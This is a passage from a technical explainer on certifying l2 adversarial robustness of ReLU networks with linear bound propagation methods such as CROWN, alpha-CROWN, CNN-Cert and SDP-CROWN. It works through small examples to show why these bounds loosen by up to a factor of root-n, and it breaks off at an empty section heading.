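# Bound propagation for certifying ℓ2 adversarial robustness, and why it fails at larger perturbations

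## What does it mean to certify a network against ℓ2 perturbations?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in some set. In the most studied case, the network classifies images, and the goal is to prove that it predicts the same class for every image close to a given one. Most tools that scale to large networks use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the values in one layer, uses them to derive limits for the next layer, and continues to the output. These tools work well when each pixel value may change by at most a small fixed amount, but they prove much less when the limit is on the total Euclidean length of the change, and less still as the permitted length grows.

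Networks need proofs of robustness because of adversarial examples, inputs that differ slightly from ordinary ones and make the network err. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the systematic study of these inputs to two groups. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem to find harmful changes. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". Such changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, so testing a network on ordinary noisy images is a poor way to detect them. Researchers have proposed many defences supported only by the failure of known attacks, and better attacks have repeatedly weakened them.

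### The optimisation problem

A ReLU network alternates linear maps with one very simple nonlinear function. Let x be the input, a list of n pixel values, and let x̂ be the particular image to certify. Starting from x⁽⁰⁾ = x, layer k computes

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, then x⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾).

Training fixes the weights W⁽ᵏ⁾ and the biases b⁽ᵏ⁾. ReLU(t) = max(t, 0) acts separately on each entry of z⁽ᵏ⁾, which is called that neuron's pre-activation. A convolutional layer fits the same formula, with a matrix that is mostly zeros and repeats the same few weights many times. The last layer, N, has no ReLU. Its output f(x) = z⁽ᴺ⁾ holds one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

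Suppose the correct class is i. The margin against a rival class j is the score of i minus the score of j, or c·f(x), where c has a 1 in place i, a −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, pose the certification problem as

minimise c·f(x) over all x with ‖x − x̂‖₂ ≤ ρ.

Here ‖v‖₂ is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The permitted inputs form an ℓ2 ball with centre x̂, and ρ is the perturbation radius. If the minimum is positive, class i scores higher than class j for every input in the ball. The two image datasets in the experiments, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), have ten classes each, so every image needs nine such proofs, one for each rival class. The ℓ∞ version of the problem has the same objective but replaces the ball with a box, in which each value may change by up to a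 fixed amount independently of the others.

Without the ReLUs, the margin would be a linear function g·x + h, and its minimum over the ball would be easy to compute. It would equal g·x̂ + h − ρ‖g‖₂, which an attacker would reach by moving a distance ρ from x̂ in the direction −g. With ReLUs, each hidden neuron is either on and passes its pre-activation through, or off and outputs zero. The network is linear only within a region where no neuron switches, and the ball may overlap many such regions. The network with the fewest neurons in the 2025 experiments, an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100, has up to 2²⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 10⁶⁰. A verifier also has to establish which of these patterns cannot occur inside the ball, though most of them never do when the ball is small.

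### Attacks and verifiers

An attack searches the ball for an input with a negative margin. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes small steps that lower the margin and moves the point back into the ball whenever it leaves. If PGD finds an input with a negative margin, the network is not robust at x̂. A failed attack doesn't show that the network is robust, because PGD may have stopped in a local minimum while there was an adversarial example elsewhere in the ball.

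A verifier computes a lower bound on the true minimum, and if that bound is positive, the image is certified. A negative bound from an incomplete verifier is inconclusive, because there may be an adversarial example or the bound may be too low. A complete verifier, given enough time, settles every case with either a proof or a counterexample. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

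*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that first tries a linear lower bound that takes little compute and, if that is inconclusive, splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". The result is "unknown" if the search runs out of time, so under a time limit even a complete method behaves like an incomplete one.

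For a single image, one can also look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. A successful attack gives an upper bound on its size, since the smallest such perturbation can be no larger than the one the attack found, and a verifier gives a lower bound. Zhang (2021), in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, suggests a binary search over the radius to find the largest ball that a given verifier can certify.

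### Verified accuracy and the attack upper bound

Researchers more often fix the radius and report verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at that radius. Both conditions matter because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A wrong prediction can also be certified if the network gives the same wrong label to every input within the radius.

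The attack upper bound is the share of test images on which the attack finds no error. Call the verified accuracy V, the attack upper bound A, and the true share of correctly classified, robust images R. Then V ≤ R ≤ A, and

A − V = (R − V) + (A − R).

The first bracket is the looseness of the verifier, and the second is the weakness of the attack. An experiment measures only their sum. For example, in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) trained an MNIST network with 81.9% accuracy under PGD at radius 1.58 and 62.8% verified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies somewhere in that 19-point gap, but these two figures alone don't determine where.

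The upper bound that an attack gives can be very loose. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) presents an attack that lowered the upper bound by more than 22 percentage points relative to PGD on one MNIST network adversarially trained for ℓ∞. The same paper notes that upper bounds, especially for ℓ2, depend mostly on which adversarial examples the attacks find.

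A stronger verifier can sometimes show why certified accuracy falls below the upper bound from an attack. On an MNIST network called ConvSmall at radius 0.3, α-CROWN, a widely used bound propagation verifier, certifies 0% of images, while PGD gives an upper bound of 84.5%. That gap could be due to a weak verifier or a weak attack. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) certified 84.5% with a stronger method. This matches the PGD bound, so R is exactly 84.5% for those test images, and α-CROWN's entire shortfall is due to its loose bounds.

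The 2025 and 2026 papers, which supply most of the direct measurements of this problem, come from one group at the University of Illinois Urbana–Champaign and share three authors. Their figures conflict on the small MNIST network with two hidden layers. At radius 1.0, the attack upper bound was 54% in 2025 and is 50.5% in 2026, but a computationally intensive semidefinite verifier called BM-Full had already certified 53% in 2025. A stronger attack could explain a small fall, but not one below 53%, because no attack can succeed on an image with a correct certificate. The 2025 test set had 200 images, so 53% is 106 images and 50.5% is 101. If the test set is unchanged, the attack broke at least five certified images. A change of network or images is an unlikely explanation, because the 2026 paper says that it reuses the networks, radii and settings, and α-CROWN scores 1.5% on this network in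 both papers. Numerical error in the semidefinite solver is possible. The 2026 paper does not discuss the discrepancy, and until it is explained, differences of a few percentage points on this network mean little.

### How large is the perturbation?

The meaning of a radius such as 24/255 depends on how pixel values are scaled. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. The 2025 paper never states its scaling, but writing radii over 255 implies that values run from 0 to 1, so that 1/255 is one level. (If the networks instead took standardised inputs, with each colour channel divided by its standard deviation, the same radius would mean a smaller change to the picture.) A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. An attacker with a radius of 24/255 can change a single value by 24 levels, or every value by 24/√3072, about 0.43 of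 a level. The table gives both extremes for the radii in the 2025 experiments.

| Images | Radius ρ | Change if one value moves | Change if all values move equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 values) | 1.0 | 255 levels, black to white | 9.1 levels |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 levels | 2.7 levels |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | 24/255 | 24 levels | 0.43 of a level |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 levels | 0.14 of a level |

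These changes are small. If the CIFAR-10 perturbations were spread evenly across an image, saving it would erase them, because every pixel value would round back to the original. The verification problem treats pixel values as continuous and does not clip the ball to the valid range, so the ball around a handwritten digit includes inputs whose background pixels are below the value for black. A certificate therefore covers some inputs that no image file could store, which makes it harder to obtain but no less valid.

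Leino and colleagues list 0.3 and 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for CIFAR-10 as the common radii. The values 1.58 and 36/255 come from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which chose ℓ2 balls with roughly the same volume as familiar ℓ∞ boxes, using the conversion ρ₂ = √(d/π) · ρ∞, where d is the number of input values. For MNIST, d = 784, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 becomes 1.58, about half the smallest distance between any two digits in the dataset. For CIFAR-10, the paper converts 2/255 into 36/255, which requires d = 1,024, the number of pixels. With all 3,072 colour values, the formula gives about 63/255. The standard CIFAR-10 radius is therefore well below the volume match that was meant to justify it. The 24/255 and 8/255 in the table are smaller still, and even the perturbations this literature calls "larger" look slight to the eye.

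*Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) proves that when an ℓ2 ball and an ℓ∞ box have equal volume, the fraction of that volume they share tends to zero as the dimension grows. In high dimensions, nearly all of the box lies towards its corners, outside the ball, and nearly all of the ball lies outside the box, at points where at least one value has moved further than the box allows. Knowing that a defence covers one set therefore gives almost no information about whether it covers the other.

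### Why study ℓ2 at all?

One reason is mathematical. The ℓ2 constraint couples the input values because they share a single budget of squared change. If one value in the CIFAR-10 example moves by the full 24 levels, the other 3,071 cannot move at all. If it moves by 12, the others can still move by a combined ℓ2 length of √(24² − 12²), about 20.8 levels. In an ℓ∞ box, each value has its own limit, regardless of how the others move. The ℓ2 ball is therefore a clean test of whether a verifier can track how quantities vary together. Bound propagation is weak at this because it keeps separate limits for each neuron. Euclidean length also suits Lipschitz constants, which limit how far a network can stretch a distance and give certificates that take much less computation.

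The other reason is practical. Realistic changes to a photograph are rarely small, independent adjustments to its pixels. A change of lighting or a slight rotation alters thousands of pixel values in a pattern, and the total difference can be large even though the picture shows the same thing. A generative model can describe such changes. It turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image, and a small step in the latent vector can produce a coherent change in the image. To verify robustness against these changes, one places the generative model's layers in front of the classifier, treats the pair as one network, and checks whether the prediction stays the same for every latent vector within a distance ρ of the original. Chiu and colleagues call Euclidean geometry the natural model for such latent changes, and the 2025 paper notes that researchers commonly model semantic perturbations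 as ℓ2 changes passed through generative layers.

This second reason is still more a motivation than a result. All nine networks in the 2025 experiments and all fourteen in the 2026 experiments take MNIST or CIFAR-10 pixels as input, and neither paper certifies a classifier applied to the output of a generative model.

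## How does linear bound propagation produce an ℓ2 certificate?

Linear bound propagation constructs a linear function g·x + h that never exceeds the margin inside the ball. The minimum of that function over the ball is a lower bound on the margin and takes little computation to find.

Methods that work this way are called LiRPA (linear relaxation based perturbation analysis). Early versions handled only simple layered networks. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to any network that can be written as a graph of elementary operations, and came with software that derives the bounds automatically.

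The steps are easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand. Chiu and colleagues give one in the appendix to their 2025 paper. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and a single output that plays the part of the margin. The first layer swaps the inputs, so its pre-activations are x₂ and x₁. The second layer computes the differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. The output is minus the sum of the two second-layer activations. The ball has centre (1, 1) and radius 1, so neither input can be negative, the first layer's ReLUs change nothing, and

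f(x) = −ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = −|x₁ − x₂|.

The true minimum over the ball is −√2, about −1.41. An attacker reaches it by moving a distance 1 at right angles to the diagonal, to (1 + 1/√2, 1 − 1/√2) or its mirror image. A verifier uses only the weights and the ball to compute a lower bound, which should be as close to −1.41 as possible.

### Interval propagation

The simplest method computes two numbers for each neuron, a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In the first layer these limits can be exact. Each pre-activation there is w·x + b for some row of weights w, so its minimum and maximum over the ball are w·x̂ + b ± ρ‖w‖₂. A ReLU turns the limits l and u into max(l, 0) and max(u, 0).

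In later layers, each pre-activation is a weighted sum of values that already have bounds. Its upper bound uses the upper bounds of values with positive weights and the lower bounds of values with negative weights. Its lower bound uses the lower bounds of values with positive weights and the upper bounds of values with negative weights.

In the example, x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 2, so each difference lies between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, each second-layer value lies between 0 and 2, so the output lies between −4 and 0. The lower bound of −4 is nearly three times as far from zero as the true minimum.

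Two impossible combinations produce this error. For x₁ − x₂ to equal 2, the input would have to be (2, 0), which is √2 from the centre and therefore outside the ball. Also, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both equal 2, because each is the negative of the other. Interval propagation loses this relation when it replaces the two neurons with separate ranges.

### Linear bounds on a ReLU

Linear bound propagation preserves such relations by propagating linear functions instead of ranges. The ReLU is the only nonlinear part of the network, so the method bounds each neuron's ReLU with one straight line below it and another above it. Both lines need to be valid only between that neuron's limits.

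| Limits on the pre-activation z | State of the neuron | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | always on | z | z |
| u ≤ 0 | always off | 0 | 0 |
| l < 0 < u | unstable | αz, for any α from 0 to 1 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

The two lines coincide with the ReLU when a neuron is always on or always off, so all the error comes from unstable neurons. For an unstable neuron, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line αz is valid for any slope between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

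The smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), known as the triangle relaxation. The upper line runs along one side, and the lower lines with α = 0 and α = 1 run along the other two. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). If the limits are −r and r, the gap is r/2.

The slope α of the lower line is a free choice, and early methods fixed it by a rule. Fast-Lin (2018) made the lower line parallel to the upper one, with α = u/(u − l). *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which allows the two slopes to differ and chooses α to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 to the left of zero plus (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The total is linear in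 α, so the best choice is α = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise.

### The backward pass

The method combines these lines into one linear function of the input, working backward from the output. The margin is c·z⁽ᴺ⁾. Substituting z⁽ᴺ⁾ = W⁽ᴺ⁾x⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᴺ⁾ turns it into a constant plus a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs, where aᵢ is the weight on neuron i. To get a lower bound, the method must replace each term aᵢ ReLU(zᵢ) with something no larger.

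If aᵢ is positive, the lower line does this. If aᵢ is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality, so the method needs the upper line. For an unstable neuron:

- aᵢ ReLU(zᵢ) ≥ aᵢαᵢzᵢ when aᵢ ≥ 0;
- aᵢ ReLU(zᵢ) ≥ aᵢuᵢ(zᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) when aᵢ < 0.

The right-hand sides are linear in the pre-activations. The method collects their coefficients and constants, substitutes z⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾x⁽ᴺ⁻²⁾ + b⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾, and treats the preceding layer of ReLUs in the same way. When it reaches the input, the expression has the form g·x + h. Li and colleagues compare the procedure to backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, because both run from output to input and take a similar amount of time.

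In the example, suppose that interval propagation has supplied limits of −2 and 2 for both second-layer neurons. The upper line is then z/2 + 1. Both neurons have weight −1 in the output, so the method uses the upper line for each:

f(x) ≥ −[(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] − [(x₂ − x₁)/2 + 1] = −2.

The terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel, leaving g = 0 and h = −2. The bound improves from −4 to −2 because both neurons are still written as functions of the same inputs, so their opposite changes offset each other.

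The method's bound of −2 is the exact minimum of −|x₁ − x₂| over the square in which x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 2, reached at the corner (2, 0). The remaining error arises because this square encloses the ball and includes points outside it, such as that corner.

The backward pass also gives a tighter bound when applied to the margin than when applied to the two class scores separately. Subtracting an upper bound on the rival's score from a lower bound on the correct class's score can assume two different inputs at once, because the worst input for one score may not be the worst for the other. Zhang and colleagues note that merging the subtraction into the last layer's weights improves the bound, and starting from c·z⁽ᴺ⁾ does this.

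### Minimising over the ball

The last step is the one that depends on the shape of the input set. Over the ball, the exact minimum of g·x + h is g·x̂ + h − ρ‖g‖₂, as it would be for a network without ReLUs, so the perturbation lowers the bound by ρ‖g‖₂. In an ℓ∞ box, every input value can move by the full ρ against the sign of its coefficient, so the perturbation lowers the bound by ρ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, or ρ‖g‖₁.

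The norm applied to g in this step is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. For a perturbation limited to ρ in the ℓp norm, with p ≥ 1, Zhang and colleagues give the penalty as ρ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. So ℓ2 is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1.

This makes it easy to adapt an ℓ∞ verifier to ℓ2, since only the final norm has to change. It also means the method uses the ball's shape only when minimising a linear function of the input. The lines around each ReLU still have to hold for every combination of pre-activations within the limits, including combinations no input in the ball can produce. For a layer of n neurons, this can loosen the bound by up to a factor of √n.

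### Where the intermediate limits come from

The method needs lower and upper limits, l and u, on every neuron's pre-activation before it can bound the activation with lines. Either interval propagation or the backward pass itself can supply them. To find l for a hidden neuron, one treats its pre-activation as the network's output, runs the backward pass from there, and minimises the resulting linear lower bound over the ball. Repeating the calculation on the negated pre-activation and changing the sign of the result gives u.

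The method must compute the limits layer by layer. The first layer's limits are exact because no ReLU comes before it. These limits determine the first layer's lines, which the method needs to find the second layer's limits, and so on to the output.

In the example, the first-layer limits are 0 and 2, so both neurons there are always on and cause no error. The pre-activation x₁ − x₂ is therefore an exact linear function of the input, with g = (1, −1) and h = 0. It is zero at the centre of the ball, and ‖g‖₂ = √2, so its limits are −√2 and √2. The other second-layer neuron has the same limits. Both upper lines are now z/2 + √2/2, and the backward pass gives

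f(x) ≥ −√2/2 − √2/2 = −√2,

which is the true minimum.

| Method | Limits on each second-layer neuron | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation throughout | −2 and 2 | −4 |
| Backward pass from the output, limits from interval propagation | −2 and 2 | −2 |
| Backward pass for every neuron, with the dual norm | −√2 and √2 | −√2, exact |

The last two rows use the same network, ball and final pass. Only the limits on two hidden neurons differ, and this difference determines whether the answer is exact or about 41% too pessimistic.

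Chiu and colleagues use the example to compare ordinary bound propagation, which they report gives −2, with their own method, SDP-CROWN, which gives −√2. They conclude that SDP-CROWN tightens the bound by a factor of √2. But they get −2 because they take the intermediate limits from interval propagation to keep the example simple. The same appendix also describes computing the limits by treating each neuron as an output, and with the ℓ2 dual norm, ordinary bound propagation then gives −√2 as well. The case for SDP-CROWN therefore has to rest on other evidence.

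The answer is exact partly because the example is symmetric. At the worst input, one second-layer neuron is at its upper limit and the other is at its lower limit. The upper line touches the ReLU at both limits, so neither neuron contributes any error. In a wide layer, the neurons generally cannot all be at their limits at once, so the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up.

Computing good limits for the hidden layers takes most of the time. A backward pass for one margin multiplies a single vector by each weight matrix in turn, but computing limits for a hidden layer of n neurons requires n such vectors. For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give CROWN's total running time as O(m²n³), so doubling the width multiplies the work by about eight.

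Xu, Shi and colleagues describe two hybrids that need less computation because they use a backward pass only for the final output. One takes the intermediate limits from interval propagation, as in the second row of the table. The other uses a forward mode, which computes linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the input, layer by layer. They find the interval hybrid the most efficient for training robust networks, which requires new bounds at every step. Li and colleagues describe running the backward pass for every neuron as the simplest and tightest option.

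### What α-CROWN optimises

CROWN's area rule fits each lower line to its own neuron and ignores the rest of the network. This can give a loose bound even with two neurons. Take a network with one input x whose margin is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, and let x range from −0.5 to 1.5, the ball of radius 1 around 0.5.

The first neuron has limits −0.5 and 1.5, so the rule sets α₁ = 1. The second has limits −1.5 and 0.5, so the rule sets α₂ = 0. The lower bound on the margin is (α₁ − α₂)x = x, and its minimum is −0.5, although |x| is never negative. If the two slopes are equal, whatever their value, x cancels and the bound is 0, which is exact.

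α-CROWN finds such slopes by optimising the final bound directly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slope of every unstable neuron as a variable. For an ℓ2 ball, the quantity to maximise is

g(α)·x̂ + h(α) − ρ‖g(α)‖₂, with every α between 0 and 1.

Their printed formula takes a minimum over α, which must be a mistake, since the most useful lower bound is the highest one. The software computes how the bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1. In the two-neuron example, this lowers α₁ and raises α₂ until they are equal. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the software can stop at any point. Chiu and colleagues ran 300 steps in their 2025 experiments.

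An alternative is to give the whole problem to a linear programming (LP) solver, using the triangle relaxation to constrain each unstable neuron. Salman and colleagues showed that the best possible slopes give the same bound as the LP if both use the same intermediate limits. Gradient steps may not reach the best slopes, so α-CROWN's bound might be slightly looser than the LP's.

α-CROWN can do better than an LP with fixed intermediate limits because it can improve those limits along with the final bound. The limits also come from backward passes, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. An LP solver must keep them fixed, since making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. In one illustration in *Fast and Complete*, α-CROWN quickly reached a tighter bound than an LP that used the initial limits. A new LP that used α-CROWN's improved limits was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN.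 The paper estimates that α-CROWN is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving an LP, though its benchmark experiments cover only ℓ∞ perturbations.

The optimiser has less control over the upper lines because their slope and height depend only on l and u. Changing α can improve them only by tightening these limits. In the three-layer example, changing α has no effect. No first-layer neuron is unstable, so that layer has no slopes to adjust, and both second-layer neurons have negative weights, so they use their upper lines. If interval propagation supplies the limits, the bound stays at −2 however long the optimiser runs.

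### Convolutional networks

The algorithm applies unchanged to a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across the image, but a verifier that writes the layer as an ordinary matrix wastes work. With a 3 × 3 filter on a 28 × 28 MNIST image, each output depends on 9 of the 784 pixels, and the verifier stores and multiplies zeros for the other 775.

*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by keeping the bounds in convolutional form. In a 3 × 3 convolution, each neuron depends on a 3 × 3 patch of the previous layer, so the backward pass stores coefficients only for that patch. The patch has the same shape at every position, but the coefficients vary because each neuron in it has its own limits and its own lines. Passing back through another 3 × 3 convolution widens the patch to 5 × 5, then to 7 × 7, and so on. The rule for choosing between upper and lower lines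 and the dual-norm step stay the same. *CNN-Cert* also has linear bounds for other common components, including max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small region.

With the same ReLU lines, CNN-Cert and CROWN give the same certificate, so the convolutional form only saves time. Boopathy and colleagues give its running time as O(r²m⁶k⁴n³) for m layers with n filters of size k × k and an image of size r × r. Treating the same network as fully connected takes O(r⁶m²n³). The convolutional form is therefore faster by a factor of (r/mk)⁴, which should shrink as the network gets deeper and its patches grow to cover the image. For 3 × 3 filters, this factor is about 30 for a four-layer MNIST network and 5 for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The measured speed-ups over Fast-Lin were 10.5 and 4.5. Because the formula ignores constant factors, these measurements can fairly test only whether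 the speed-up is smaller for the CIFAR-10 network, as the formula predicts, and it is.

Much of this gain was also available by running Fast-Lin with standard sparse-matrix software, which skips the zeros. Boopathy and colleagues wrote such a version, and for ℓ2, CNN-Cert was between 1.4 and 5 times as fast as it on five purely convolutional networks. CNN-Cert's largest advantage was over a method based on the dual of the LP. That method was feasible on only the smallest of the five networks, where it took 236 seconds per image for ℓ2 and CNN-Cert took 0.88.

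### The first ℓ2 results

The CROWN and CNN-Cert papers report an average certified radius instead of verified accuracy at a fixed radius. They find the largest certifiable radius for each image by binary search. Each trial must recompute all the intermediate limits because they change with the radius.

On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified an average ℓ2 radius of 0.228, compared with 0.189 for Fast-Lin, a gain of 21%. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, the radii were 0.075 and 0.059, a gain of 26%. CROWN took about 4 seconds on average on the MNIST network and 22 on the CIFAR-10 network, roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin. The gains for ℓ∞ on these networks were also 21% and 26%, so CROWN's better lower lines did not address any weakness specific to ℓ2.

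CNN-Cert's results contain an early sign of such a weakness. Boopathy and colleagues also ran attacks to find small perturbations that change the prediction. The ratio of the attack's size to the certified radius measures the remaining uncertainty about the size of the smallest such perturbation. The table gives the average attack size and certified radius over ten images, and the ratio of those averages.

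| Network | Certified ℓ2 radius | Size of ℓ2 attack | Attack ÷ certificate, ℓ2 | Attack ÷ certificate, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers, 5 filters | 0.179 | 3.14 | 17.5 | 3.0 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 20 filters | 0.124 | 3.02 | 24.3 | 4.4 |
| MNIST, 5 layers, 5 filters | 0.126 | 1.84 | 14.6 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 10 filters | 0.032 | 0.42 | 12.9 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 5 filters | 0.034 | 0.66 | 19.4 | 5.5 |

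The attack's perturbation is 3 to 5.5 times as large as the certified radius for ℓ∞, and 13 to 24 times as large for ℓ2. According to the paper, all the certified methods leave a significant gap, but its discussion of the results does not compare the two norms.

In the same experiments, Boopathy and colleagues compared CNN-Cert with a Lipschitz bound that multiplies the norms of the layers. They describe the Lipschitz bound as very loose, and it was on the five networks in the table, where it certified ℓ2 radii between 0.002 and 0.049. But on a four-layer MNIST network with batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, it certified an ℓ2 radius of 0.302, about nine times the 0.033 that CNN-Cert certified by tracking every neuron.

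Weaker ℓ2 attacks could explain some of the difference between the norms in the table. A much smaller network, fully connected with two layers and 20 neurons per hidden layer, provides a partial check. On this network, the smallest perturbation the attack found is about 2.4 times the certified radius for both norms. For ℓ∞, the complete verifier Reluplex computed the exact smallest harmful perturbation, which averaged 0.083. The attack found 0.087 and CNN-Cert certified 0.037, so nearly all of the gap came from the certificate. No exact ℓ2 figure is available to confirm that the same is true for ℓ2. Still, the ratios for the two norms are similar on this network and differ greatly on networks with thousands of neurons, as one would expect if the ℓ2 bounds become looser when they combine more neurons.

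## Why does describing neurons one at a time lose so much against an ℓ2 ball?

Even when linear bound propagation has exact lower and upper limits for every neuron, together those limits allow a much larger region than an ℓ2 ball. Take a layer whose n pre-activations can be any point within a distance ρ of zero. Each pre-activation can reach ρ or −ρ, so those are its exact limits. But when one is at either limit, the other n − 1 must be zero. If all n move away from zero by the same amount, each can move at most ρ/√n.

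The limits don't capture this trade-off. The points that satisfy them form a box, and at each corner all n pre-activations are at a limit simultaneously. A corner is ρ√n from the centre, so with 100 neurons it is ten times as far out as the farthest reachable point. The linear bounds on the ReLUs have to hold at the corners too. Chiu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclosing the ball in a box can effectively multiply the attack radius by √n.

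### A sum of ReLUs

In the slides for that paper, Chiu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two neurons. The same function with n inputs shows how the loss grows:

f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − … − ReLU(xₙ), with ‖x‖₂ ≤ ρ.

An attacker wants to maximize the sum of the positive entries of x. For a given length, this sum is largest when all the entries are equal, so the best attack sets each one to ρ/√n. The true minimum is therefore −n · ρ/√n = −ρ√n.

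Linear bound propagation starts from the exact limits −ρ and ρ, for which the upper line is x/2 + ρ/2. Every ReLU has weight −1, so the method uses the upper line for each:

f(x) ≥ −½(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) − nρ/2.

Here every entry of g is −½, so ‖g‖₂ = √n/2, and the offset h is −nρ/2. Minimising over the ball subtracts ρ‖g‖₂ and gives

−nρ/2 − ρ√n/2 = −ρ(n + √n)/2.

This is (1 + √n)/2 times the true minimum. The table uses ρ = 1, and its last row has as many neurons as a CIFAR-10 image has values.

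| Neurons n | True minimum | Linear bound propagation | Interval propagation | Linear bound ÷ true minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.41 | −1.71 | −2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | −10 | −55 | −100 | 5.5 |
| 3,072 | −55.4 | −1,564 | −3,072 | 28 |

Better intermediate limits can't help here, because the limits are already exact. They helped in the three-layer example, where a corner of the box was reachable, but no corner is reachable in this case. Optimising the slopes α doesn't help either, since no neuron uses its lower line.

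Using the dual norm in the last step removes exactly half of the error, since minimising over the box instead would give a bound of −100 for 100 neurons. But the dual norm applies only to g. The method has already fixed h = −50 by the time it reaches the input, and this accounts for all of the remaining error.

Suppose we keep the same g but require the bound to hold only inside the ball. Then h can be as high as the minimum of f(x) − g·x over the ball. This expression equals −½(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), so its minimum is −ρ√n/2, or −5 for 100 neurons. With h = −5, the final bound is −5 − 5 = −10, which is exact.

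No other linear lower bound that is valid over the box is tighter. The one above equals f at every corner, and any other valid bound must be at or below f there. Since both bounds are linear, the other is no higher anywhere in the box. A better bound has to exceed f at some corner that no input can reach.

The best linear bound over the ball always gives the exact minimum, because the constant function equal to that minimum is a valid linear bound with g = 0. The loss therefore doesn't come from using linear functions. But finding the best linear bound is as hard as the original verification problem, so verifiers use bounds over a box instead.

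### What the √n theorem covers

Chiu and colleagues prove a more general result for a single ReLU layer, c·ReLU(x), with any weights c, on a ball centred at zero. The vector g₋ is g with its positive entries set to zero. For the same slopes, ordinary bound propagation gives the offset −ρ‖g₋‖₁, while the highest offset valid over the ball is −ρ‖g₋‖₂, which SDP-CROWN attains.

The ℓ1 norm of a vector with n entries is at most √n times its ℓ2 norm, so the offset can improve by a factor of at most √n. Reaching that factor requires n negative weights of equal size, as in the sum of ReLUs. With only one negative weight, the offset doesn't improve. For a large number of weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, about half are negative and the factor is roughly √(n/π), or 5.6 for 100 neurons.

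The 2025 paper states this inconsistently. Its abstract says "up to" and its discussion of the theorems says "at most", but a later passage wrongly says that the offset is "at least" √n times tighter. The conclusion also describes the result as one about a "one-neuron network", but the theorem is about one layer. With one neuron, √n is 1, so there would be no gain.

The factor also applies only to the offset, not to the whole bound. For two neurons, the paper reports an improvement of √2, which matches the offset's rise from −1 to −0.71. The bound on f rises only from −1.71 to −1.41, a factor of 1.21.

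There is no such theorem for a ball centred elsewhere or for a deeper network. If the centre is far enough from zero, every neuron is always on or always off, and the loss disappears. For realistic networks, Chiu and colleagues measured the offsets on a fully connected MNIST network and two convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, averaging over ten images with nine rival classes each. α-CROWN's offset was consistently lower than SDP-CROWN's, and on the two convolutional networks it dropped sharply as the radius grew. This supports the direction of the theorem but can't test the size of the gap it predicts. The averages also run over layers, and each layer's offset includes the offsets of all later layers, so the ratio between the two methods doesn't isolate any single layer.

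### Geometric and functional loss

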